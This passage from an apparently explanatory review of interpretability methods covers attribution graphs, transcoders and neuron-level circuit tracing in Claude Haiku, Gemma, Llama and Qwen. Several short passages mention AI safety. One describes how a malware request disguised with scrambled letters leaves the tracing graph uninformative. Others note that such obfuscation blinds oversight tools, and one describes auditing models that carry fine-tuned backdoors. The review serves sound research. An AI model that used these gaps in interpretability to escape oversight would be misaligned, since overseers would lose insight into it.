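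Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs provided "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so this is not an estimate for Haiku's behaviour in general. They add that their published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

In one of these successes, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. Rhyme features triggered by "it" had activated them. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only at the end of the second line.

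They tested this by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the probability of the last word only when they did it at the line-break token, which is good evidence that Haiku planned this rhyme in advance.

But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned in the others, or the transcoder may have lacked the necessary features. An attribution graph can provide evidence that a mechanism exists, but a mechanism's absence from the graph is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it.

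### When error nodes hide the mechanism

Ameisen and colleagues' clearest example of the method failing is a disguised request for malware. The prompt uses scrambled letters and random capitals to ask for an Office macro that searches for passwords, and the model refuses. In the graph, features related to refusal are active where the reply begins, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. The trace stops there, so the graph doesn't show how the model recognised the request as harmful.

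The transcoder was trained on ordinary text, so it probably reproduces the model's activity poorly on text like this. This seriously limits its use in safety work, because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual inputs. Average scores on ordinary text may therefore overstate how much the graphs would explain in the cases that matter most for oversight.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, and error nodes don't mark this gap. Sometimes a feature matters because something has switched it off. For example, Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. To explain why Haiku made up an answer, a researcher would need to know why the declining features were inactive, but by default the graph doesn't include them. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about a known person,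 Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin.

Features can also be too specific to show what different prompts have in common. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Two graphs can therefore have different nodes even if the model uses the same mechanism for both prompts. This makes it harder to tell whether an explanation holds beyond its own prompt. Larger transcoders make the problem worse because their features tend to be more specific.

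### Testing the graph against the model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which can reach the same output as the original model through different computations. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested mechanistic faithfulness by changing features in the original model and checking whether the effects matched the graph's predictions.

The researchers calculated what the MLP outputs would be with a feature suppressed or strengthened, held those outputs fixed over a range of layers, and let the rest of the model run. In the acronym example, suppressing a word's features weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features that promote "DA" as the start of the answer, as expected from the graph.

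In a second example, 18L completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. In the graph, the words "plays" and "sport" activate features that promote sports in general, while features for Michael Jordan promote basketball and work against football. Suppressing either group of features had a large effect on the "basketball" logit but much less effect on the other group, which supports the idea that the two groups act in parallel.

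These tests are less strict than they may seem. The researchers usually had to push features to a negative multiple of their normal activity, because setting them to zero often changed the output too little. They suspect the features capture the mechanisms only partly. They also generally tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect, which favours positive results. They kept the attention patterns fixed, so the tests can't detect effects that depend on changes in where heads attend.

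Some of the agreement is also automatic. With attention fixed, a feature's direct effect on another feature follows almost entirely from the weights used to draw the edge. If a graph shows that feature A activates B, which activates C, then suppressing A will weaken B more or less by construction. Checking whether C and the output also change is more informative. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard effects on the output as the most important evidence. They also labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

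In a more systematic test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the graph in turn and measured how much the features downstream of it changed. The rank correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.72. Features with more predicted influence therefore tended to have larger effects, but a rank correlation doesn't show that the predicted sizes were right. The figure probably also includes some of the automatic agreement.

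The most demanding test made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, then compared the effects layer by layer. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. Both measures got worse over further layers. The directions of the effects drifted apart gradually, but their sizes diverged drastically, and more so with larger transcoders. This is probably because the original model rescales its residual stream in response to a change, while the local model keeps the old scaling.

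The graphs are therefore more reliable for effects a few layers away than for long chains of causes. The case studies could still succeed because they tested coarser predictions, such as whether suppressing a whole group of features lowers the probability of a particular word.

### Shorter paths can leave out real steps

Cross-layer transcoders get higher replacement scores largely because their paths are shorter, but the original model may take the longer path. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for which the correct completion is "Denmark". The per-layer graph includes a path through seven Copenhagen features in successive layers. In the cross-layer graph, features in the first layer replace them.

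This is a helpful simplification if the later features only repeat the earlier ones. But in the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the city and country features then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. If the original model works this way, the graph with the better score describes the mechanism less accurately.

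*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small model that computes logical functions by a known mechanism. The model works in several steps, each depending on the one before. The cross-layer transcoder can replace these steps with a sum of one-step effects that gives the right outputs but hides the intermediate computation. The sparsity penalty plausibly encourages this, because a feature that writes its final result directly to a later layer can make an intermediate feature unnecessary, and fewer active features mean a lower penalty.

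The toy model doesn't show how often this happens in language models, but it means that a high replacement score is weak evidence about how many steps a model takes. If a graph shows two features contributing to an answer in parallel, one may act through the other in the model itself. A per-layer graph for the same prompt is a useful check, because its features can't skip layers in this way.

### Open models since 2025

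Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the Haiku experiments, because the company has not published the model's weights. It did release software for applying the method to open models, announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025). People can also create graphs in a web browser on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the internals of language models.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the *circuit-tracer* software and use it to reproduce some of the Haiku findings in Gemma-2 2B. Like Haiku, Gemma goes through an intermediate step representing Texas when it names the capital of the state containing Dallas. It also has a set of features for the output language. Gemma normally continues the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" in Spanish, but it continued in English when the researchers set its Spanish features to −2 times their normal value.

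The first release of *circuit-tracer* supported only Gemma-2 2B and a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. By November 2025, the library could handle models of up to 14 billion parameters. A later version lists transcoders for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced Neuronpedia graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include attention as well as MLP features. The method therefore carries over to many models, but this doesn't show that the graphs are complete or that the mechanisms match those in Haiku.

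Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues from several research groups compared types of transcoder on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Cross-layer transcoders generally gave higher, though not dramatically higher, replacement scores than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters. The researchers also report that error nodes often block the important paths.

Their experiments show that a replacement model can become better at imitating the original model's output without giving graphs that explain more of it. They trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further to make the replacement model's predictions more like the original's. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score, which measures the graphs' coverage, got slightly worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

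Two papers report higher coverage than in the example graphs from 18L. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) introduces an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and gives approximate scores for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, a larger model from Alibaba, and averaged the scores over 100 prompts. The table lists these results with the "telephone" graph from 18L. All the scores are for cross-layer transcoders, and those for 18L and Qwen are from before pruning.

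| Source | Model | Replacement score | Graph completeness score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18L | 0.61 | 0.80 | One example prompt |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B | About 0.8 | About 0.95 | Approximate figures for both models |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.617 | 0.902 | Average of 100 prompts |

The rows can't be read as a ranking because the models and prompts differ. Draye and colleagues illustrate their library with an easy prompt, 'The opposite of "large" is', for which the GPT-2 graph has a replacement score of 0.77. Zhuo and colleagues excluded easy cases. They kept a prompt only if the model predicted the right token with a probability below about 82%, the token was rare, and it had not appeared earlier in the prompt. The last condition rules out copying tasks such as IOI, which rely heavily on attention. Like many circuit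 studies, theirs also leaves out the model's mistakes.

The Qwen result also shows how different the two scores can be. More than a third of the influence on the output starts at error nodes, even though completeness is 0.902. We would expect this after four or five steps if features account for about 90% of each step.

Zhuo and colleagues improved coverage by changing how the transcoder's active features are selected. The simplest version allows 10 in each of the model's 36 layers, but some layers are much harder to imitate than others. With that limit, the transcoder missed over 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 and less than 4% in the last layer. Their method instead selects the 360 strongest features across all layers, so the difficult middle layers can have more. This raised the average replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 without increasing the total number of active features.

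The comparison included a transcoder with JumpReLU, the activation function that Ameisen and colleagues used. It had the worst reconstruction error of the four types tested, at 32%, but the second-best replacement score, at 0.589. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to the transcoder's larger number of active features, 452 per token, which gave influence more paths through the graph. A transcoder with a better replacement score can therefore produce a graph that is harder to read.

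Transcoders improve slowly as they get larger. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued far beyond the sizes they tested, halving the unexplained variance would take roughly 76 times as many features. Training already takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. A transcoder with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours by their estimate.

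## Subject-verb agreement traced through neurons

Training a transcoder is worthwhile only if a model's own neurons can't be used to trace circuits just as well. Arora and colleagues concluded that neurons had performed poorly in earlier circuit studies largely because of how researchers measured them. They tested neurons by tracing how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between a singular and a plural verb. Most researchers had assumed that neurons were unsuitable because many of them fire on unrelated inputs.

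Their benchmark, which Marks and colleagues used earlier, consists of pairs of unfinished sentences that differ in whether one noun is singular or plural. The next word should be "does" after "The athlete that the managers like" and "do" after "The athletes that the managers like". "Managers" is plural in both, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get the first sentence wrong. They measure performance as the logit difference between the two verb forms.

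The benchmark has four sentence types, the simplest of which is just "The parents" or "The parent". For each type, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. The scores therefore show whether a circuit works on new sentences of the same type, but not whether it works on another type.

### Where to measure a neuron

Each neuron in Llama's MLP layers multiplies two numbers, here called "gate" and "up". Both are weighted sums of the residual stream:

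activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU(z) is z × σ(z), where σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The down-projection then multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's fixed output vector and adds up the results to get the MLP output.

According to Arora and colleagues, earlier work that compared neurons with learned features treated each number in the MLP output as a neuron, even though each one mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the down-projection, and their circuits became about 100 times smaller for similar scores. They attribute this to SiLU acting on each neuron separately, which encourages training to give individual neurons distinct roles. Nothing similar applies to individual numbers in the output.

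### The RelP attribution rule

That change removed much of the advantage of sparse autoencoders, but not all of it. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by replacing integrated gradients with RelP, a rule that they and another group developed at about the same time. If a is a neuron's activation on one sentence and a′ its activation on the paired sentence, then:

RelP score = (a − a′) × slope of the performance measure with respect to a

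The researchers calculate the slope on a simplified copy of the model that holds most non-linear steps fixed at the values they had on that sentence: the attention patterns, the factors that rescale the residual stream, and the σ part of SiLU. They use this copy only to calculate slopes, and they test the finished circuit on the original model.

Freezing these steps avoids some misleading slopes. When a neuron's gate is −1.28, SiLU outputs −0.28, but its slope is zero because the curve is at its lowest point. An ordinary gradient would therefore attribute none of that output to the gate. With σ frozen at 0.22, the slope is 0.22, and multiplying it by the gate value of −1.28 gives the full −0.28.

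Multiplying gate and up requires another correction. If σ is frozen at 0.5, the gate is 2 and up is 3, the activation is 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3. Multiplying each input by its slope gives 2 × 1.5 = 3 for the gate and 3 × 1 = 3 for up. The total is 6, twice the activation, and this doubling would repeat at every MLP layer along a path. RelP therefore halves the slopes at each such multiplication, so the scores add up to the right total.

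RelP needs one backward pass through the model, while integrated gradients needed ten in this study. However, RelP does not seem to be better for every kind of circuit. On the MIB benchmark, whose nodes are whole attention heads and MLP layers, the average distance from perfect faithfulness in Llama 3.1 was 0.08 for both RelP and plain EAP, and 0.10 for EAP-IG.

### About 200 neurons and 100,000 edges

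With both changes, a circuit of about 200 neurons reached a task faithfulness close to 1 and a residual performance close to 0, matching the features from sparse autoencoders. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and a neuron used at two positions in the sentence counts as two of the 200. The comparison favored the autoencoders, because their circuits could include the error term as a node.

A circuit of only 200 neurons is plausible because mean ablation preserves whatever the sentences have in common, so the neurons only have to carry the difference between singular and plural. The circuit also excludes attention, which keeps running during the test.

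Arora and colleagues looked at the neurons in a larger, 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". At "secretaries" and "near", the important neurons are generally in the middle layers and represent whether the noun is plural. At "cars", they are in the last layers and represent the form of the verb. Attention heads presumably carry the information from the subject to the last word, but a circuit of neurons doesn't show that step.

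One neuron in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages. Its automated description, that it fires on words indicating qualities or categories, would do little to help someone understand the circuit. The researchers found the plural-noun pattern by reading the texts that activate the neuron most.

The connections between neurons are much less sparse than the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues ranked the edges between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, and the best method needed about 100,000 edges to pass a faithfulness of 0.8. A person can read a list of 200 neurons, but a full account of how they interact would be too long to read.

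Neurons still gave smaller circuits than the alternatives when the researchers compared each activation with zero instead of its value on a second sentence. This matters for behaviours that have no obvious second sentence to compare against.

Arora and colleagues repeated the paired experiment on Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Circuits built from activations were again far smaller than those built from MLP outputs, by a factor of about 100 in the 2-billion-parameter model. They describe the neuron circuits as close to those from sparse autoencoders, a slightly weaker result than in Llama. Increasing the number of autoencoder features from about 16,000 to 65,000 in the smaller model made little difference. The advantage of measuring activations carries over to a second model family, at least for this task. The experiments did not test whether the two families use similar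 neurons.

### Coverage and transfer without a second model

Neurons have better coverage because their contributions add up exactly to the MLP output. A researcher may leave out thousands of weak neurons but can examine any of them later, which isn't possible with the error nodes in an attribution graph. A trace through neurons could continue past the point where the graph of Haiku's malware refusal stopped, although the neurons might be hard to interpret on such unusual text.

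Using neurons also makes it easier to study a new model, because researchers don't have to train a transcoder for it first. The advantage is greater for researchers following a circuit through training, since a transcoder trained on one checkpoint may not fit the next.

Researchers can also compare neurons between a model and its fine-tuned copy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap did this with models that had gained hidden behaviours, such as backdoors, through fine-tuning. They report that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had, and that the comparison helps auditors find the hidden behaviours.

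This does not mean that a particular circuit carries over to a different model. Neuron 4140 in layer 17 of Llama does not correspond to a neuron with the same number in Gemma. As with attention heads, researchers have to match neurons by function.

### Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model

Agreement is a narrow test, so it provides little evidence about whether most neurons are interpretable. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied this broader question in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They began by setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. This raised the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, by only 2.9%. Damage to particular abilities could still be more serious than the small rise in average loss suggests.

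They then grouped each neuron's strong activations into "modes", according to which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons they affected. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and another model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. Its predictions were 95% accurate when the alternatives were random text. This is a fairly easy test, because a description that just says "Colorado" would separate a passage about Denver from random text, even if it might not predict how the neuron responds to a passage about Utah.

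In a harder test, the researchers used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at every token. They ablated the neuron and then substituted the estimates. This repaired 73% of the ablation damage that any such substitution could repair. The figure applies to strong activations, where the descriptions work best. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

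inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, questioned the sparsity figure. The model sends each token through a few selected experts and also through one shared expert that is always on. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts in each layer, or 7.8%, but left the shared expert untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share they kept to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. The model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than the original figure suggests.

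The same test on 23 open models gave mixed results on the effect of model size. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of models that don't use mixture-of-experts, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

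These numbers are compatible with a 200-neuron circuit for agreement. Two hundred neurons are enough to decide between "is" and "are" when everything else stays at its average. Predicting the whole range of possible next words takes far more, and a full account of how a model processes one token might involve hundreds of thousands.

### Was superposition the wrong diagnosis?

Researchers turned to learned features mainly because of polysemanticity, where a single neuron responds to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap, but polysemanticity can have other causes. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a network that has no more concepts than neurons but represents them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons.

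Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who also worked on the Goodfire study, helped produce some of that evidence. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, where a car detector appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published example.

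A retraining experiment provides more direct evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Because the size hadn't changed, this suggests that a lack of space was not what forced the original network to combine unrelated concepts. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, but still didn't mix in unrelated objects.

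Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases in language models as "recursive generalization", where a neuron gradually extends its function to related inputs. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Someone who saw only the final result might think the neuron combined unrelated things.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the loosest measure.

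The tools and the standard both changed between these two figures, so comparing them doesn't show how much cleaner models have become. The 90% figure counts a neuron as having one main function even if it has related offshoots, and Cammarata says the figure depends on the cutoff for weak activations. The essay is informal, and its strongest experiment concerns an image network. It makes a good case that some famous examples were misread, but its case that superposition plays no part in language models is weaker.

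*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) takes a position between the two. Linsefors expects overlapping concepts in the residual stream, where there is more need to save space, but not among MLP neurons. Overlap everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting it would probably take up more space than the overlap saved. This would fit the results on agreement, where circuits made of neurons were small and circuits made of numbers written to the residual stream were about 100 times larger. It remains a hypothesis about typical models, supported mostly by theoretical arguments.

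### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have a consistent effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A neuron in layer 28 fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron doesn't mention "John".

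Shone and Dunlap, who did this work in a research programme run by Anthropic, therefore looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This figure is a share of cases where a neuron is active, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. The "John" neuron, for example, isn't counted in the 1% even though it fires on unrelated subjects.

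They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If that holds generally, researchers can interpret neurons in different layers with the same tools, which would remove one reason to train a transcoder that spans several layers.

Facts were harder to trace to specific neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so each part of the mechanism was interpretable, but no single neuron stored the fact.

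Neurons also did reasonably well in practical tests. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text without any further training. These neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

### How far the baselines explain the disagreement

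Ameisen and colleagues had also compared neurons with transcoders, and found that neurons did much worse. Their baseline included the neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold. But this threshold may include neurons that have no effect on the word being explained and exclude less active ones that determine it. RelP ranks neurons by their effect on the answer, so it should pick out a smaller and more relevant set. Arora and colleagues point out that the same tracing method still needs to be tested with neurons in place of transcoder features.

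Their results only partly fill that gap. On agreement, they compared neurons with sparse autoencoders rather than cross-layer transcoders, and measured how well a circuit reproduces one contrast, whereas Ameisen and colleagues judged graphs that try to trace a whole output back to the prompt. The choice of baseline is therefore a good reason to doubt that neurons are as poor as they looked in 2025, but it doesn't show that neurons match transcoders.

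Part of the dispute may also come from using different names for the same units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In late layers, nearly half of the active features were close copies of single neurons, reading and writing in almost the same directions and firing at the same times. The remaining features might represent useful combinations of neurons or be artifacts of the transcoder's training.

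Researchers prefer learned features to neurons largely because descriptions of features score better on automated tests. The "John" neuron shows how a description based only on inputs can make a neuron look less coherent than it is. Features from randomly initialised models also score well on these tests.

Even with a fairer baseline, neuron circuits would be too long to read. For the simple question about Texas and Austin, Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons and then picked out by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions. They name this as a limitation of their method and have since built an automated system for tracing and describing such circuits. Researchers who group neurons still have to make some of the choices that learned features were meant to settle, such as which neurons belong together and what to call the group. But they can check a group of neurons against the original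 model's activations, with no reconstruction error.

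## The capital of the state containing Dallas, traced in several models

Researchers have used both transcoder features and neurons to trace how models answer the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" This is the closest the field has come to repeating an experiment on feature-level circuits. A model could answer "Austin" in two steps, by identifying Texas as the state and then retrieving its capital, or it could use a memorised direct link between Dallas and Austin.

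### The original trace in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and grouped the features in the resulting attribution graph by hand. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which makes the names of capitals more likely. The Texas and "say a capital" groups activate a "say Austin" group. The graph also has a path from Dallas to "say Austin" that bypasses Texas, so Haiku seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

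The researchers tested this by suppressing one group at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku continue with something other than a capital.

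They then traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Some swaps required activating the new features more strongly, and in those cases the new features represented places that aren't US states.

The swap is good evidence that Haiku can get from a state to its capital, and that this route can override the shortcut. It doesn't show how much of the normal answer comes through Texas. Measuring that would require blocking the direct path from Dallas to "say Austin" and leaving everything else running.

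### Transcoder features in Gemma

The Texas step also appears in Gemma-2 2B, the model used in most of the detailed follow-up work. In their report on open replications, Lindsey and colleagues from several research groups describe the graphs as generally sensible, with "some uninterpretable components and missing pieces". They add that a graph can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin on one prompt but can't directly show how it stores facts in general.

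Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, started from a public Gemma graph of the Dallas question in which a person had put 21 features into five groups. Its graph completeness score was 0.70 but its replacement score was only 0.30, so most of the influence on the answer passed through something other than the chosen features. Their automatic method put 458 features into eight groups and raised the scores to 0.83 and 0.53, which still left nearly half of the influence outside the groups.

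The automatic method tests each feature on four or five extra prompts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and names the feature after the words it responds to. It labels one feature "say capital" because, on the extra prompts, that feature fires on whichever word comes just before "capital". On the Dallas prompt alone, the feature would look like a detector for "is", the word it fires on there.

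To compare the two groupings, Birardi and Paulo took the same question for each of the other 49 states and tried to change the answer to "Austin" by suppressing features from the original state's graph and activating features from the Dallas graph. This worked for 38 states with the hand-made groups and 40 with the automatic ones. Random features worked for none, and the 100 most influential features in the Dallas graph worked for six. A state counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked at any strength they tried, which is a lenient test. For the control with influential features, they ran a similar search over strengths but not over combinations, though this difference does not easily explain so large a gap.

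Across all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, the automatic groups redirected the answer 73% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random features. On other two-step questions, the same method succeeded on 78% of pairs for questions about who wrote the book featuring a given character, 42% for who founded the company that makes a given product, and 19% for the first names of painters. Some failures suggest that the groups were less specific than their names. For example, trying to replace Vermont with Kansas produced "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka.

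Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tested how often the intermediate step appears. They wrote 100 questions, half about states and half about countries, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini describe and group Gemma's features. It produced a group for the right state or country for 97 questions. For two others, the features were present but GPT-5 mini had not grouped them, and for one they were missing from the pruned graph. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling their activity raised it, including on questions that Gemma had got wrong.

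These graphs hold attention fixed, so they don't show how Gemma connects the words of the question. Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to trace that part of the computation on the same Dallas prompt. In their trace, information about "state" moves to the word "containing", and an attention head then matches "containing" with "Dallas". This adds to the transcoder account but doesn't confirm it, because the two methods trace different things.

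### Neurons in Llama

Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and a different unit, the neuron. For 50 questions about state capitals, they traced the sum of the five highest logits and kept neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of it. They excluded 12 neurons by hand. They picked out 23 of the 257 neurons traced on the Dallas question, and these fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had described in Haiku: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

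Some of the neurons fit their group only loosely. One of the two neurons in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. A neuron in the "say Austin" group fires on words ending in "un". The Texas group, which matters most for the two-step account, has only two neurons.

To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied each one's activity by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the new answers fitted the groups' labels. For instance, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but the wrong one. Because they chose a separate multiplier for each group, the results show that these groups can change the answer in the expected way, but not how much each one normally contributes.

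A test of one neuron across all 50 questions gives better evidence of whether the mechanism generalises. The neuron, in layer 23, had the highest attribution score in the "say a capital" group. By changing only its activity, the researchers could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron therefore has a similar function for many states. The switch also suggests that the model had the state's name available when it produced the capital, as the two-step account predicts.

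### Grouping neurons automatically

Choosing 23 neurons out of 257 leaves a lot of room for judgement, so the same four researchers built a system that groups and labels neurons automatically. They tested it on the same questions in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and have also used it to study a prompt that elicits harmful medical advice.

ADAG describes what each neuron does on a prompt with two lists of numbers. The input attribution has one number for each token in the prompt, and the output contribution has one for each of the model's top answers:

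input attribution = (token's vector) · (slope of the neuron's activation with respect to that vector)

output contribution = (neuron's activation) × (slope of the answer's logit with respect to that activation)

The slopes come from RelP. Researchers usually label a neuron by looking at the text around the tokens it fires on and the next words it directly promotes. But in Llama, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain most neurons' activations only in the first three layers. ADAG's lists include influences from further back and effects on later positions.

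The system then compares every pair of neurons. Let A be the similarity of their input attributions on a prompt and C the similarity of their output contributions, with 1 for a perfect match and any negative value set to 0. Then:

similarity = 2 × A × C / (A + C)

Two neurons with A = 0.9 and C = 0.3 get a similarity of 0.45, below the ordinary average of 0.6. If two neurons push the answers in opposite directions, C and the similarity are both 0, even if the same words activate both neurons. ADAG averages the similarity over the prompts where both neurons appear, then groups the neurons with a standard clustering algorithm. The researchers have to set the number of groups, and they chose 64 for the capitals questions.

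Finally, language models write candidate descriptions of each group, and another model uses each description to predict the group's numbers. The system keeps the description that gives the best predictions. On the hand-made groups, its descriptions of inputs scored about as well as an expert's (0.77 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect), and its descriptions of outputs scored better (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison favours the system, because it could submit the best of 20 attempts.

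On the Dallas question, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting most groups to zero barely changed this, but two had large effects:

- Without a group labelled "capital city first token", the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Removing the same group also favoured the state's name on the two other questions with published results. "California" became the top answer on one, and "Georgia", already the top answer on the other, rose to 96.5%.
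- Without a group labelled "Dallas Texas", "Austin" fell to 52.7%, while "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%.

The results also help explain a mistake. On the question whose answer is Atlanta, Llama's top answer was "Georgia", at about 63%. Removing a group labelled "state name bias" made "Atlanta" the top answer, at 43.6%. This is a useful example because circuit studies seldom cover errors. However, removing the same group also made the model less confident in "Sacramento" on the California question.

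Arora and colleagues say that these results match their earlier ones without any human in the loop, but the match is only partial because ADAG put Dallas and Texas in one group. This probably stems from how ADAG measures similarity. "Texas" doesn't appear in the question, so the activity of Texas neurons, like that of Dallas neurons, traces back largely to the word "Dallas". If both also promote the same answers, ADAG can't separate them. It therefore distinguishes identifying the place from naming a capital but misses the step from Dallas to Texas, and a memorised shortcut could produce the same two groups.

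### The repeat on Qwen3 32B

The researchers ran ADAG on the same questions in Qwen3 32B, a larger model, and found a cleaner circuit, with a broad group for capitals, groups for particular states, and a group that suppresses the names of states. Qwen gave "Austin" a probability of nearly 100%. Removing the broad group cut this to 1.0% and produced answers such as "City" and "Dallas". Removing a group labelled "Austin Dallas capital" cut it to 2.6%, and the top answers became "O", "S" and "Sac", which could all begin the names of other capitals.

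Like Llama, Qwen has separate groups for naming a capital and for choosing which one. But it again has no separate Texas group, and the label of the group for this state combines the city in the question with the answer.

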